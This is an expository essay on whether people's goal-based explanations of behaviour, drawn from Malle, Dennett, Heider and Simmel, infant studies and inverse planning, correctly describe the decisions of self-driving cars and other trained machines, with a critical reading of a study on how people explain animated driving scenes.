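# Whether goal-based explanations of behaviour carry over from human observers to machine decisions

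## What it means to explain an action by its goal

A teleological explanation accounts for an action by the goal or purpose it serves, as when we say that someone is learning Polish to talk to her grandmother. People routinely explain each other's actions this way, and they do the same with animals and machines. This habit now matters to design in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, takes up Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's argument that because people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations of those agents in the terms they use for human behaviour. The explanations they expect may be wrong, because a trained program selects its actions by a procedure that nobody wrote down and that may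 contain nothing resembling a purpose.

### One stop, four explanations

A self-driving car stops at a crossing while a woman walks across. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which centres on an experiment with short driving videos, distinguishes four ways to explain why the car stopped.

- Teleological: "It stopped in order to let her cross." The answer cites a goal, a purpose, a function, an intention or a desire.
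- Mechanistic: "It stopped because its camera picked up a person and the controller applied the brakes." The answer cites earlier events or conditions, and assumes that the same conditions would produce the same stop again.
- Counterfactual: "If nobody had been crossing, it would have driven on." The answer cites a way in which things could have gone differently.
- Descriptive: "It stopped because it came to a standstill." This only rephrases the event. Strictly it explains nothing, but people often offer such sentences as explanations.

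Real answers seldom use only one mode of explanation. "If it had not stopped, it would have run her over" is grammatically a counterfactual, but it gives the purpose of stopping. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish it from a standard counterfactual by what it changes. A standard counterfactual removes the cause (no woman on the crossing), so the vehicle does not stop. In this sentence, the woman is still there but the vehicle does not stop, and harm follows. "It braked because it saw her and had to let her over" gives both a mechanism and a purpose.

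Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, observes that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than", and the answer depends on what follows it. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, starts with an autonomous car that brakes hard when another vehicle merges, although it could have slowed smoothly, or kept its speed and counted on the other driver to yield. "To avoid a crash" explains why the car did something, but not why it braked hard, since slowing smoothly might also have avoided the crash.

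Teleological explanations also make a causal claim. A goal lies in the future, so it cannot itself cause a car to brake. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore restate the purpose of the stop as a fact about the car's processing: the car computed that not stopping would have worse consequences than stopping. That is a fair description of a car with a planner that scores possible futures. For a car that runs on a trained network, it is a guess about the network that someone would have to check.

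### Reasons, histories and plain causes

According to the psychologist Malle, ordinary people explaining a behaviour first decide whether it was intentional. The older textbook account, as *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* (Malle, 2003) describes it, was that they look for whatever varies together with the behaviour. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) lists five conditions that people require before they call a behaviour intentional: a desire for an outcome, beliefs about how the behaviour leads to that outcome, an intention to perform the behaviour, the skill to do so, and awareness of doing it.

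People cite plain causes for behaviour that fails the test, but have three further kinds of explanation for behaviour that passes. *F.EX*, Malle's (2000) manual for classifying explanations, shows how to tell these kinds apart. One of its recurring examples is Anne, who drove above the speed limit.

If a woman was speeding because she didn't look at her speedometer, the explanation gives a plain cause and implies that the speeding had no purpose. If she was speeding to be on time, the explanation gives a reason, in this case a desire. "She was speeding because her presentation was starting soon" also gives a reason, this time a belief, although the sentence mentions no mental state. Malle's test for a reason is to rephrase the explanation with "and that was her reason for choosing to". The rephrasing makes no sense for a woman whose stomach hurts because she ate too many cherries, since she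 never chose the pain, so the cherries are a cause. The agent must also have had the reason in mind, at least dimly, and regarded it as reasonable grounds for acting.

An explanation can also give the history behind a person's reasons. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, use the example of Jessie, who punished her son. "She thought that he was the one who broke the window" gives her reason. "She is a tyrant" gives a trait that led her to have such reasons. The trait isn't itself her reason, because Jessie would never have thought "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." Finally, an enabling factor explains how an intended action succeeded. "Phoebe got all her work done because she had a lot of coffee" doesn't explain why she wanted to do the work.

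The explanations of why the car stopped fit this scheme only partly. "To let her cross" has the form of a reason, and "because engineers trained it in city traffic" resembles a history. "Because a woman was crossing" could give a belief on which the car acted, with the words "it registered that" left out, or a plain cause, as when a draught slams a door. Knobe and Malle show how wording can hide this distinction. "She is taking an umbrella because it's going to rain" and "because she thinks it's going to rain" can express the same hypothesis about what led to the action. With a person, a listener can ask which was meant, but studying the sentence can't settle the matter for the car.

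Two of Malle's experiments are relevant to applying this scheme to machines. In the first, one group of students judged how intentional 20 behaviours were, and another group explained them. The more intentional the first group judged a behaviour to be, the more the second group explained it with reasons rather than causes (a correlation of .93). In the second experiment, Malle gave people explanations of two ambiguous behaviours, one of them Anne's speeding, and asked whether the behaviours were intentional. People judged the same behaviour intentional if they had read a reason for it and unintentional if they had read a cause. So an explanation that seems only to report an intention can lead people to believe there was one. The behaviours were all human, but saying that a car did something "to let her cross" probably has a similar effect.

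Explanations also depend on who gives them. Across six studies with more than 600 participants and over 5000 explanations, Knobe and Malle report that people explaining their own behaviour gave about one and a half times as many reasons as observers did, while observers gave about twice as many histories. When observers gave reasons, they leaned slightly towards desires, whereas the people who had acted leaned heavily towards beliefs. Knobe and Malle suspect that observers rarely know what the agent had noticed or considered, but can often infer a desire from general social rules and practices. Someone watching a self-driving car is always an observer, so the explanation "to let her cross" may reflect what drivers at crossings usually want more than it reflects anything about this car.

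### Dennett's three stances

Malle's subject is what people do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why it works. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting a system. From the physical stance one uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its design calls for. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. (Pump it full of liquid helium and it's back to physics.)

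The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and Dennett gives a procedure for it:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule these are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within reach.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
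4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

An observer can apply this procedure to the car without examining its internal workings. The car has cameras facing forward, so it ought to believe that there is a woman on the crossing. It is a vehicle for carrying people through traffic, so it ought to want to arrive and to injure nobody. A rational agent with that belief and those desires brakes.

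Predictions based on a person's goal can hold even when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a driver who intends to get home would take another road if her usual one were closed. A list of the turns she normally makes would no longer predict her route. Dennett gives a more elaborate example, in which a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle competes with an ordinary human to predict what will happen. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by computing every intersection and near-collision on the way. Anyone without the idea of a goal would be unable to explain how the human succeeded.

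The prediction gives the end but leaves the route open. In chess, the intentional stance typically narrows an opponent's many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. Without a further condition, the stance also applies too easily. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay put, and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. The same objection applies to any goal that an onlooker thinks up after seeing what a machine did.

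Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter, and that a system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity is in the fullest sense a believer. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), the definition of such a system holds "whatever its innards". Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, points out that some computers therefore undeniably qualify, because the test is pragmatic and makes no reference to whether they really have beliefs. Other philosophers require more before they will call a goal the agent's own. Successfully predicting that a car will brake may still leave an engineer without a correct account of why it braked.

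### Policies and rewards

These machines mostly learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and training adjusts it to obtain more of a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns the reward. Training produces a policy, which *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) defines as a function from states to actions, usually with some randomness. *BXRL* (2026) expresses the same idea as the probability of each action given what the agent observes.

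In a toy example, a simulated delivery car loses 1 point for every time step, gains 20 for reaching its depot, and loses 100 if it hits a pedestrian, which also ends the run. The car is just before a crossing, four moves from the depot, and a pedestrian on the crossing will be gone after one step. If the car waits, it scores −1 for waiting, −4 for driving and +20 for arriving, a total of 15. If it drives, it scores −1 and −100, a total of −101. These totals are the actions' Q-values. A Q-value is the future reward expected from taking an action in a given state, here assuming that the car takes the best actions afterwards. When the crossing is empty, driving has a Q-value of 16 and waiting has 15. A well-trained policy therefore waits for pedestrians and otherwise drives on.

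A policy is defined only as a link from situations to actions, with no mention of a goal. The designer had a goal and wrote a reward function to match it as well as she could. *BXRL* deliberately separates the behaviour someone wants explained, such as a robot's walking gait, from the reward. It treats that behaviour as a separate measurement on the policy, while training optimises the reward alone. The reward also leaves much about the policy undetermined. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that strategies with equal returns can differ significantly in substance.

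In the toy case, suppose that throughout training a lamp above the crossing lights up whenever a pedestrian steps onto the road. One policy could learn to brake in response to pedestrians and another in response to the lamp. They would earn the same scores and look the same on film.

### Three ways for an explanation to carry over

The claim that goal-based explanations "carry over" to machines means at least one of three things: people offer and accept such explanations for what machines do, the explanations help people predict what a machine will do, or they identify what produced the machine's action.

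Acceptance is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can ask people to explain what they saw or to rate other people's explanations. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni propose that people judge an explanation of behaviour by its simplicity and its rational support, which is roughly how far it makes the action a rational choice. An observer can assess both without knowing anything about the mechanism that produced the behaviour.

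A separate test is whether people who have been given an explanation can predict the action in a new situation better than people who haven't. Goal-based explanations won't necessarily do best on this test. Gyevnar and colleagues cite studies of simple automated decisions, such as whether a driver is over the alcohol limit, in which counterfactual explanations satisfied users more than mechanistic ones and were better at helping them predict the system. They doubt that this extends to a system as complicated as a self-driving car.

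Production concerns fidelity, the match between an explanation and the process that made the decision. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) expresses the gap as a distance, $|P_R - P_R^H|$, where $P_R$ is the model by which an agent operates and $P_R^H$ is the agent's estimate of the model that a human observer has of it. It proposes that the agent keep this distance low. Measuring such a distance is hard, even when the agent states its reasons in words. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which a model's stated reason matched the correct label from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but *Why2Speak* cautions that this agreement does not establish that the stated reason reflects the computation behind the decision.

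In three hypothetical cases, a car stops and the explanation given is "it stopped in order to let someone cross". The cases show that people can accept such an explanation, the explanation can predict what the car does, and the goal can produce the behaviour, each without the other two.

Training left the first car with a useless habit of braking after every eighth move, whatever is on the road. People see only one clip, in which a woman happens to be on the crossing when the car brakes, and they immediately accept the explanation that it stopped to let her cross. The explanation is wrong, because the car would have stopped without her, and it doesn't help them predict the next stop.

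The lamp causes the second car to brake. A viewer who thinks it silly to ascribe purposes to software rejects the explanation that the car brakes to avoid hitting pedestrians. If she still uses that explanation as a rule of thumb, she predicts every stop correctly, because the lamp and the pedestrians always appear together on this road.

The third car has a planner that compares possible moves, estimates the harm to anyone nearby, and chooses to stop so that a man can cross. The car's radar detects the man behind a parked van, but the viewers can't see him, so to them the car has stopped at an empty crossing. The explanation that it stopped to let him cross is correct, but the viewers reject it. They also couldn't use it to predict the next such stop, because they can't tell when somebody is hidden.

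How well a goal predicts behaviour can still be evidence of what produces it, if the situations vary enough. When the lamp is switched off, the second car drives at the pedestrian, and the failed prediction shows that the lamp had been controlling the brakes. An Alignment Forum essay on the intentional stance argues that a model of a system's goals should mirror the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible if it is to hold up in unfamiliar situations. Dennett makes a related argument about a simple thermostat, which has so few links to the world that the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and little ties its internal states to heat in particular. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit. A policy trained on one road with one reliable lamp is much closer to the simple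 thermostat. "Stops for pedestrians" and "stops for the lamp" fit it equally well, however many stops an observer correctly predicts on that road.

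## Moving shapes on film: how observers arrive at a goal

Someone watching a self-driving car sees little beyond its movement and its surroundings. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, gave their viewers even less information. They showed 114 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle's outline opens and closes like a door. The film-makers moved cardboard figures a short distance on a glass plate between exposures.

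In the film, the large triangle goes into the house and shuts the door. The small triangle and the disc arrive, the two triangles fight, and the disc slips inside. The large triangle follows and chases the disc until the small triangle opens the door. The disc gets out, and it and the small triangle shut the large triangle in. The large triangle eventually gets out, chases them twice around the house, loses them, and breaks down the walls. This summary already attributes goals to the shapes. Heider and Simmel's own scene list does too, because they thought a purely geometrical one would be too hard to follow.

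The 34 women in the first of three groups of viewers only had to write down what happened in the film. One of them described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 saw the shapes as living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds). Of the 34, 19 told a connected story.

The 36 viewers in the second group were told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, then asked questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" Those questions presuppose persons and motives, so it means little that every viewer supplied them, but the agreement among their answers is more informative. All but one described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 of the 36 said that the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. In the first group, without such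 prompting, only 14 viewers explained why the disc went in, but 11 of those 14 also said that it was hiding or running for shelter. So the instructions seem to have led more viewers to give a motive, without much changing which motive they gave.

The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards, with results that matter for a later point.

Heider and Simmel point out that nobody can infer a motive just from seeing a disc move into a rectangle. The disc could be hiding, pursuing somebody or being pushed in, and viewers chose between these by what else was happening. They compare it to seeing two animals run through high grass in single file. A dog behind a rabbit is chasing it, but a big rabbit in front of a small one is leading it. Later events matter too. When the large triangle entered the house after the fight, every viewer in the first group who gave a reason said it was going after the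 disc, probably because the next scene shows it doing so.

Viewers also had to decide which things in the film were agents. A figure and the door often move together in contact, and that movement alone does not show which is pushing the other. Everyone saw the figures as moving the door. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the rest of the film, in which the figures move by themselves and the door never does.

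All these stories were false as accounts of what produced the movements, since somebody had moved the cardboard by hand. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of a scene lead to which interpretation, and deliberately did not study whether viewers were correct. Their film shows how readily people attribute goals to things that have none.

### Infants and the jumping circle

The students had grown up on stories about bullies and sweethearts, and the film may simply have reminded them of one. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested infants, who hadn't grown up on such stories. They used habituation, a method in which experimenters repeat an event until the infant gets used to it, then change something and time how long the infant looks. They take longer looking as a sign that the infant expected something else.

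The infants repeatedly saw a small circle approach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then took the rectangle away. In one test event, the small circle made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight line, as though they had expected the circle to take the shortest route now open to it. Infants who had learned only how the circle moves should have looked longer at the straight line.

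Premack and Premack (1997) describe a control group in which the small circle also jumped during the first phase, but with no barrier in its way. These infants did not react as the others had. According to Premack and Premack, the experimenters concluded that this group never treated the circle as a rational agent, because a detour isn't rational when nothing is in the way. The same research group later obtained the main result with 9-month-olds, but not with 6-month-olds. They also obtained it after removing every cue that the circle was alive, such as its moving by itself. Infants can apparently connect a thing's movements to a goal even if it doesn't look like an animal, which makes it less surprising that adults do the same with cars.

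### The goal first, the mind second

Adults who watch the jumping circle tend to say that it wants to reach the other circle and thinks the obstacle is solid. Csibra and Gergely, two of the experimenters, argue in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) that people arrive at such a description in two separate stages.

In the first stage, the observer relates the action, the state it ends in, and the circumstances. The relation has to satisfy the principle of rational action, under which an end state explains an action if and only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that state under the circumstances. A jump is justifiable if there is a wall in the way. The principle also predicts that the circle will go straight once the wall is gone.

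In the second stage, the observer attributes to the agent a desire for the goal and beliefs about the circumstances. Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. The explanation "to get to the other side" requires only the first stage, while "it wanted to be on the other side" requires both.

The two answers are different kinds of explanation, though they sound interchangeable. The first refers to something that comes after the crossing, and people accept it if being on the other side would justify crossing. The second is a causal explanation, because it refers to a desire that existed beforehand. Csibra and Gergely observe that people still judge it by asking whether being on the other side would justify crossing, without investigating whether the desire caused it. This is probably the most useful point in their paper for judging explanations of machines,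 because it means that people can move from "the action makes sense given this end" to "a desire for this end caused the action" without any new evidence.

An observer can stop after the first stage when an agent may have no mind. She can relate a robot vacuum cleaner's path to the charging dock and the furniture, and correctly predict that it will take a shorter path when someone moves the sofa, without holding any view about what is inside it. In terms of the three tests, the first stage can give people an explanation that they accept and that helps them predict, but the explanation does not cover what produced the action. Whether the vacuum cleaner "really wants" to reach the dock is a question about the second stage.

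An observer who stays at the first stage, however, can't make sense of actions based on a mistake, because she judges them by the circumstances as she knows them. If a car brakes for a shadow that it has misclassified as a person, braking serves no end in the scene she sees. It makes sense only if she credits the car with something like a false belief. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children would need the second stage, in which they reason about beliefs and desires, partly to deal with false beliefs and pretence. It lets them go on assuming that people act rationally, relative to an imagined state of affairs instead of the real one. It also lets them influence others by informing, promising or pleading, whereas someone who thinks only in ends and obstacles can change an action only by blocking the path.

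Psychologists disagree about whether infants start with the first stage alone. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, keeps the same order, in which interpreting an action as goal-directed warrants ascribing intentions, desires and beliefs to the agent. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) defend the rival view that infants are born with a system for inferring mental states and use it from the start. Csibra and Gergely admitted in 1998 that their experiments could not exclude this, since they had no way to show that an infant was not attributing a desire. They suggested testing autistic children, who have specific difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states. If such children could still predict the circle's path, the first stage could work alone, but nobody had yet run that experiment. The dispute is about how the ability develops,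 and whichever side is right about infants, an adult can relate a vacuum cleaner's path to its dock without imagining its desires.

### Inverse planning

"The most justifiable way to that end" is still a loose standard. An observer can't use it to choose between two ends that would both make some sense of a movement, or to interpret an agent that sometimes takes a bad route. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, belongs to an approach in cognitive science that replaces the standard with probabilities. A planner works out which actions would achieve a goal. In inverse planning, an observer sees the actions, assumes that a roughly efficient planner chose them, and infers the goal.

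The calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_n, s) = \frac{P(g)\,P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid g, s)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid g', s)}$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the observed actions, and $s$ is the situation, including any obstacles. $P(g)$ is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. The other factor in the numerator is how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal. The denominator sums this product over every goal under consideration.

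The assumption of efficiency enters through the probability of each action. A common choice is

$$P(a \mid g, s) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_g(a)}$$

where $C_g(a)$ is the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent begins with action $a$. Cheaper routes are more probable, and $\beta$ sets how much more. With a very large $\beta$ the agent never makes a mistake, and with $\beta$ at zero it moves at random.

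Suppose a disc moves one square at a time on a large grid, and each move carries a penalty of 1. It might be heading for a door four squares to the east, or for a small triangle two squares east and two squares north. The observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely. When $\beta$ is about 0.69, a step that shortens the remaining route gets four times the weight of a step that lengthens it. The disc moves east twice, then north.

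| Step | Probability if the goal is the door | Probability if the goal is the triangle | Probability of the door so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4/7 | 4/10 | 59% |
| East | 4/7 | 4/10 | 67% |
| North | 1/7 | 4/7 | 34% |

The first two steps each bring the disc closer to both goals, but they favour the door. A disc heading for the triangle could equally well have started by going north, so its probability is split between two good moves, while a disc heading for the door has only one. The third step leads away from the door and makes the triangle the better explanation, at 66%.

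Adding a wall in the square just west of the door and in all the squares south of it changes the result, even though the disc makes the same moves. The disc now has to go around the northern end of the wall to reach the door, so going north at the third step is no longer a detour. The two goals give exactly the same probabilities at each of the three steps (4/10, 4/10 and 4/6), so the observer is back at 50% for each goal. As with the infants' expectation about the jumping circle, the evidence for a goal depends on which other routes were available.

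### People and a program explain the same clips

In real behaviour, unlike in a grid with two goals, the possible goals are innumerable and nobody lists them in advance. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, built a program for this harder problem and compared it with people. Their clips last around ten seconds and show a blue dot that can attach itself to coloured shapes and slide them around a table. Unlike Heider and Simmel's film, each clip has a right answer, because a person steered the dot to carry out a specific task. One of the simplest of the 35 tasks was to move the red circle to the top-right corner. A harder one was to move the circles to the top right if the scene contained a triangle, and the boxes if it didn't.

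One clip usually fits several tasks. In an example from Zandonati and colleagues, the dot moves a green circle aside and then takes a purple object to the top-right corner. The task was to move the object whose colour didn't match, and the green circle was in the way. But the clip also fits the task of moving green circles to the left and then the purple object to the corner. An observer who doesn't recognise that moving the green circle was a detour infers the wrong goal.

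The program works in a loop:

1. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, watches the clip and proposes candidate explanations, written as short computer programs.
2. A planner works out how an agent could carry out each candidate in that scene, and at what cost.
3. Each candidate gets a score for how sensible the observed behaviour would have been if that had been the task.
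4. The vision-language model receives the scores and proposes better candidates.

With several clips, the program multiplies the scores, so an explanation has to make sense of all of them.

Zandonati and colleagues also asked 24 people to explain the clips, and excluded one who had misunderstood the survey. Each participant watched one clip and wrote down what the task seemed to be, then watched two more clips of the same task and revised the answer. A language model compared the participants' and the program's answers with the true task, and human evaluators checked its judgements.

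People often got the task wrong after one clip, and the program with three clips did better than people with one. When both had the same number of clips, people did better. The program matched people when it could submit its five best explanations and beat them with ten, but that comparison isn't fair because each person gave only one. Zandonati and colleagues call their survey informal, and its results support nothing more precise than this ranking.

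The scoring by rationality improves the program's performance. Zandonati and colleagues had the program act on its explanation in new scenes. After three clips, it did what the task required 59% of the time on the 25 easier tasks, compared with 22% for the vision-language model without that scoring. On the ten harder tasks, the figures were 24% and 14%.

The program completed tasks more often than it correctly identified them. For example, it might infer "move it to the top-right corner" when the task was "move it to a top corner". Acting on the first always satisfies the second, so the mistake doesn't show in the behaviour. In trials with a robot arm, the versions without the scoring never identified a task correctly but still sometimes carried one out by luck. A wrong goal can therefore produce the right behaviour across many new scenes, even when the observer has a planner and unlimited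 time.

People can also recognise goals that an agent never achieves, whereas the program gives those goals zero probability. If someone holds a mug over a coaster but then puts it down elsewhere, the program can't infer that they meant to put it on the coaster. Heider and Simmel's viewers often made inferences of this kind. Three quarters of the second group said that the large triangle was chasing, attacking or trying to catch the disc inside the house, although the disc got away. An observer who can recognise only achieved goals will misdescribe a trained agent that often fails at its task.

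### Motion that has no goal

Inverse planning produces an answer even when all the listed goals fit badly, because the denominator in Bayes' rule makes their probabilities add up to one. Suppose the disc on the open grid moves west, south and west again, away from both the door and the triangle. The probability of these moves is about 0.002 if the goal is the door and 0.001 if it is the triangle. Because the first is twice the second, the observer gives the door a probability of 67%, the same as when the disc had taken two steps straight towards it.

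People can behave in much the same way. Heider and Simmel's third group watched the film in reverse, again after being told to see the figures as persons, and all but two of the 44 saw human actions in it. One wrote of Man imprisoned by Fate and troubled by Woman and Evil, another of a prisoner whose would-be killers fail, and a third of parents quarrelling over a child. The stories varied far more than those for the forward film, which suggests that disagreement between observers is one sign that the movement supports no particular goal. But each viewer had a coherent story and no way of knowing that others disagreed.

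The obvious fix is to add "no goal" to the list of hypotheses. In the simplest version, the disc moves at random, so each step has a probability of 1/4 and any given sequence of three steps has a probability of 1/64, about 0.016. If the observer starts by giving the door, the triangle and random movement equal chances, the steps west, south and west make random movement 84% likely. After east, east and north, random movement is only 10% likely and the triangle is the most likely explanation, at 59%. The infants in the control group may have been doing something similar when they saw the circle jump over nothing and formed no expectation about its route.

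Machines without goals often move very regularly rather than at random. One example is a car that brakes after every eighth move, and another is a disc that repeats the loop "east, east, north" forever. The disc's first three steps favour the triangle over random movement by almost six to one, so an observer who compares only those two hypotheses may wrongly conclude that the disc is heading for the triangle. To catch the mistake, the observer also has to include "repeats a fixed loop" as a hypothesis and watch for longer. There are 64 possible three-step loops, and if all are equally likely beforehand, the loop hypothesis predicts the first three steps no better than random movement does. The fourth step distinguishes the loop hypothesis from the triangle hypothesis, because the triangle is now one square to the north. A disc heading for it should go north, while a disc running the loop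 will go east.

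## Explaining cars in short driving videos

Viewers have more information for interpreting a car on a road than a disc on an empty grid, because they know what crossings and exits are for. Gyevnar and colleagues used animated cars to find out which explanations of driving people give and which they like to receive. Their experiment is good evidence that people readily talk about a self-driving car's purposes, but weaker evidence that they prefer explanations of this kind to others. It can't show that these explanations are correct, because no machine made any of the driving decisions.

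Gyevnar and colleagues expected people to treat a self-driving car as an agent, unlike the simple decision programs whose users had preferred counterfactual explanations. If so, people should be less satisfied with a counterfactual such as "if nobody had been crossing, it would have driven on" and more satisfied with an explanation that mentions the car's goal. Their preferences should also be the same whether or not the car drives itself.

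### Fifty-four people explain a blue car

The researchers animated 14 traffic scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and viewed from above, with one car coloured blue. They designed the scenes so that safety, saving time and comfort would matter to different degrees. In one scene the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child comes out from behind a truck.

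The 54 participants, all from the United States, each watched seven of the scenes. The researchers told them where the blue car was heading. They also told half of the participants that it was a "self-driving car", while the other half read only about a "car". Everyone then answered four prompts in their own words. For the crossing scene, Gyevnar and colleagues print several answers with the average quality mark, out of 5, that each later received:

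| Prompt | Wording | A poorly rated answer | A well-rated answer, in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Describe the actions of the blue car" | (no ratings) | (no ratings) |
| Teleological | Explain why the car "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal" | "It just followed the directions" (2.06) | It acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) |
| Mechanistic | "Explain how the blue car was influenced in the scenario to take these actions" | "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" (2) | The pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) |
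| Counterfactual | "Describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions" | "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking" (2.13) | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) |

After discarding unusable answers, the researchers had 361 descriptions and 986 answers to the other three prompts. The counterfactual prompt produced the fewest usable answers. In a couple of scenes, such as one where the car slows for a tight bend, some people struggled to think of any change that would make the car behave differently.

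Many participants mentioned purposes when the prompt asked only for a description. Gyevnar and colleagues found wording that suggests a purpose in 138 descriptions (38%). They take this as a sign that people naturally adopt Dennett's intentional stance even when only describing what happened.

The 38% may be too high, because some phrases on the word list don't necessarily refer to a purpose. The most common was "wait to", which appeared 78 times, compared with 13 for "in order to". The list also includes "need to" and "have to", and "the car had to slow down" may mean only that the road forced it to. The figure may also be too high because participants knew the car's destination and were answering a prompt about its goal alongside the description. A cleaner test would ask some people only for a description, as Heider and Simmel asked their first group.

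### Rating the explanations

For the second study, the researchers recruited 382 other people and excluded 26 who failed an attention check. The raters first took a short lesson on the kinds of explanation and had to pass a quiz. Each rater watched one scene, without learning the car's destination, and rated 13 of the explanations that people had written for it. The researchers left out the descriptions, since the prompt for those hadn't asked for causes. Five to seven people rated each remaining explanation.

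Raters judged how much an explanation targeted the car's goals, desires or intentions ("perceived teleology" in the results), how much it targeted the actions of other road users, and how much it targeted the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned and rated whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These last three ratings were so strongly correlated (above .8) that the researchers averaged them into a single measure of quality. Finally, raters judged whether the explanation helped them decide when to trust the self-driving car and when not to.

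By these marks, 719 of the 986 explanations (73%) mixed at least two kinds. A kind counted as present if its average mark reached 3, the middle of the scale, so a stricter threshold would have lowered the share of mixed explanations. Either way, the study compares answers to different prompts, and few of those answers were purely one kind.

Raters gave higher quality marks to answers to the teleological prompt (β = .09, 95% confidence interval .05 to .13) and the mechanistic prompt (β = .10, 95% confidence interval .05 to .14) than to answers to the counterfactual prompt. Here β is the estimated gain in quality over the counterfactual prompt, after allowing for generous raters, easy scenes and unusually good explanations. Neither interval includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gains. But the choice of prompt mattered far less than whether somebody wrote a careful answer.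 Each gain is only a fraction of one step on the five-point scale, whereas the two teleological answers about the crossing lie 2.7 steps apart.

The two intervals also nearly coincide, so asking for the car's purpose worked no better than asking what had influenced it. On the trust item, both gains shrank to .04, and the interval for the teleological prompt included zero. Gyevnar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people like teleological explanations best, a conclusion that can only come from a different analysis.

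That analysis used the raters' marks for an explanation's content to predict their marks for its quality. Perceived teleology was the best predictor of both quality and trust. The researchers removed the predictors one at a time and recalculated the AIC, a measure of model fit on which lower is better. For quality, the AIC was 14,262 without teleology, compared with 14,139 without the road layout and 14,108 without the other road users. The pattern held whichever prompt the writer had answered. A mechanistic answer that also mentioned a goal tended to get better marks than one that didn't.

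Gyevnar and colleagues also checked whether the counterfactual answers were rated lower because people had put less effort into them, using length and grammatical complexity as rough measures of effort. Longer explanations did get higher ratings, but the counterfactual answers were the longest on average, at about 25 words, and still got the lowest ratings. Answers to the other two prompts were still rated higher after every control for effort.

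### Why the preference for purposes is uncertain

The effort controls don't address the counterfactual prompt's instructions. People were told to describe changes to the scene, and that the car's new actions needn't be the best ones. They were not asked to explain anything, but raters judged their answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. An answer could therefore follow the instructions perfectly and still be rated poorly.

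The printed examples also fit the theory badly, though three examples are weak evidence. Gyevnar and colleagues wanted counterfactuals that remove the cause, because they expected people to find these unsatisfying as explanations of an agent's behaviour. Of the three printed for the crossing scene, only the best-rated one removes the cause, the pedestrians. The other two keep the pedestrians and change what the car does. A fairer comparison would be to ask everybody why the car stopped and have some of them begin their answer with "if".

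The result for perceived teleology has a different weakness, because the same person rated both the teleology and the quality of an explanation. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything, which is called a halo effect. The statistical model allows for raters who are generous in general, but not for a rater who especially liked one explanation. A halo effect would also explain why the number of causes, the other road users and the road layout all predicted quality. It wouldn't by itself explain why teleology predicted quality best, although "goals, desires or intentions" is perhaps the vaguest item and so the easiest to rate highly when one likes an explanation.

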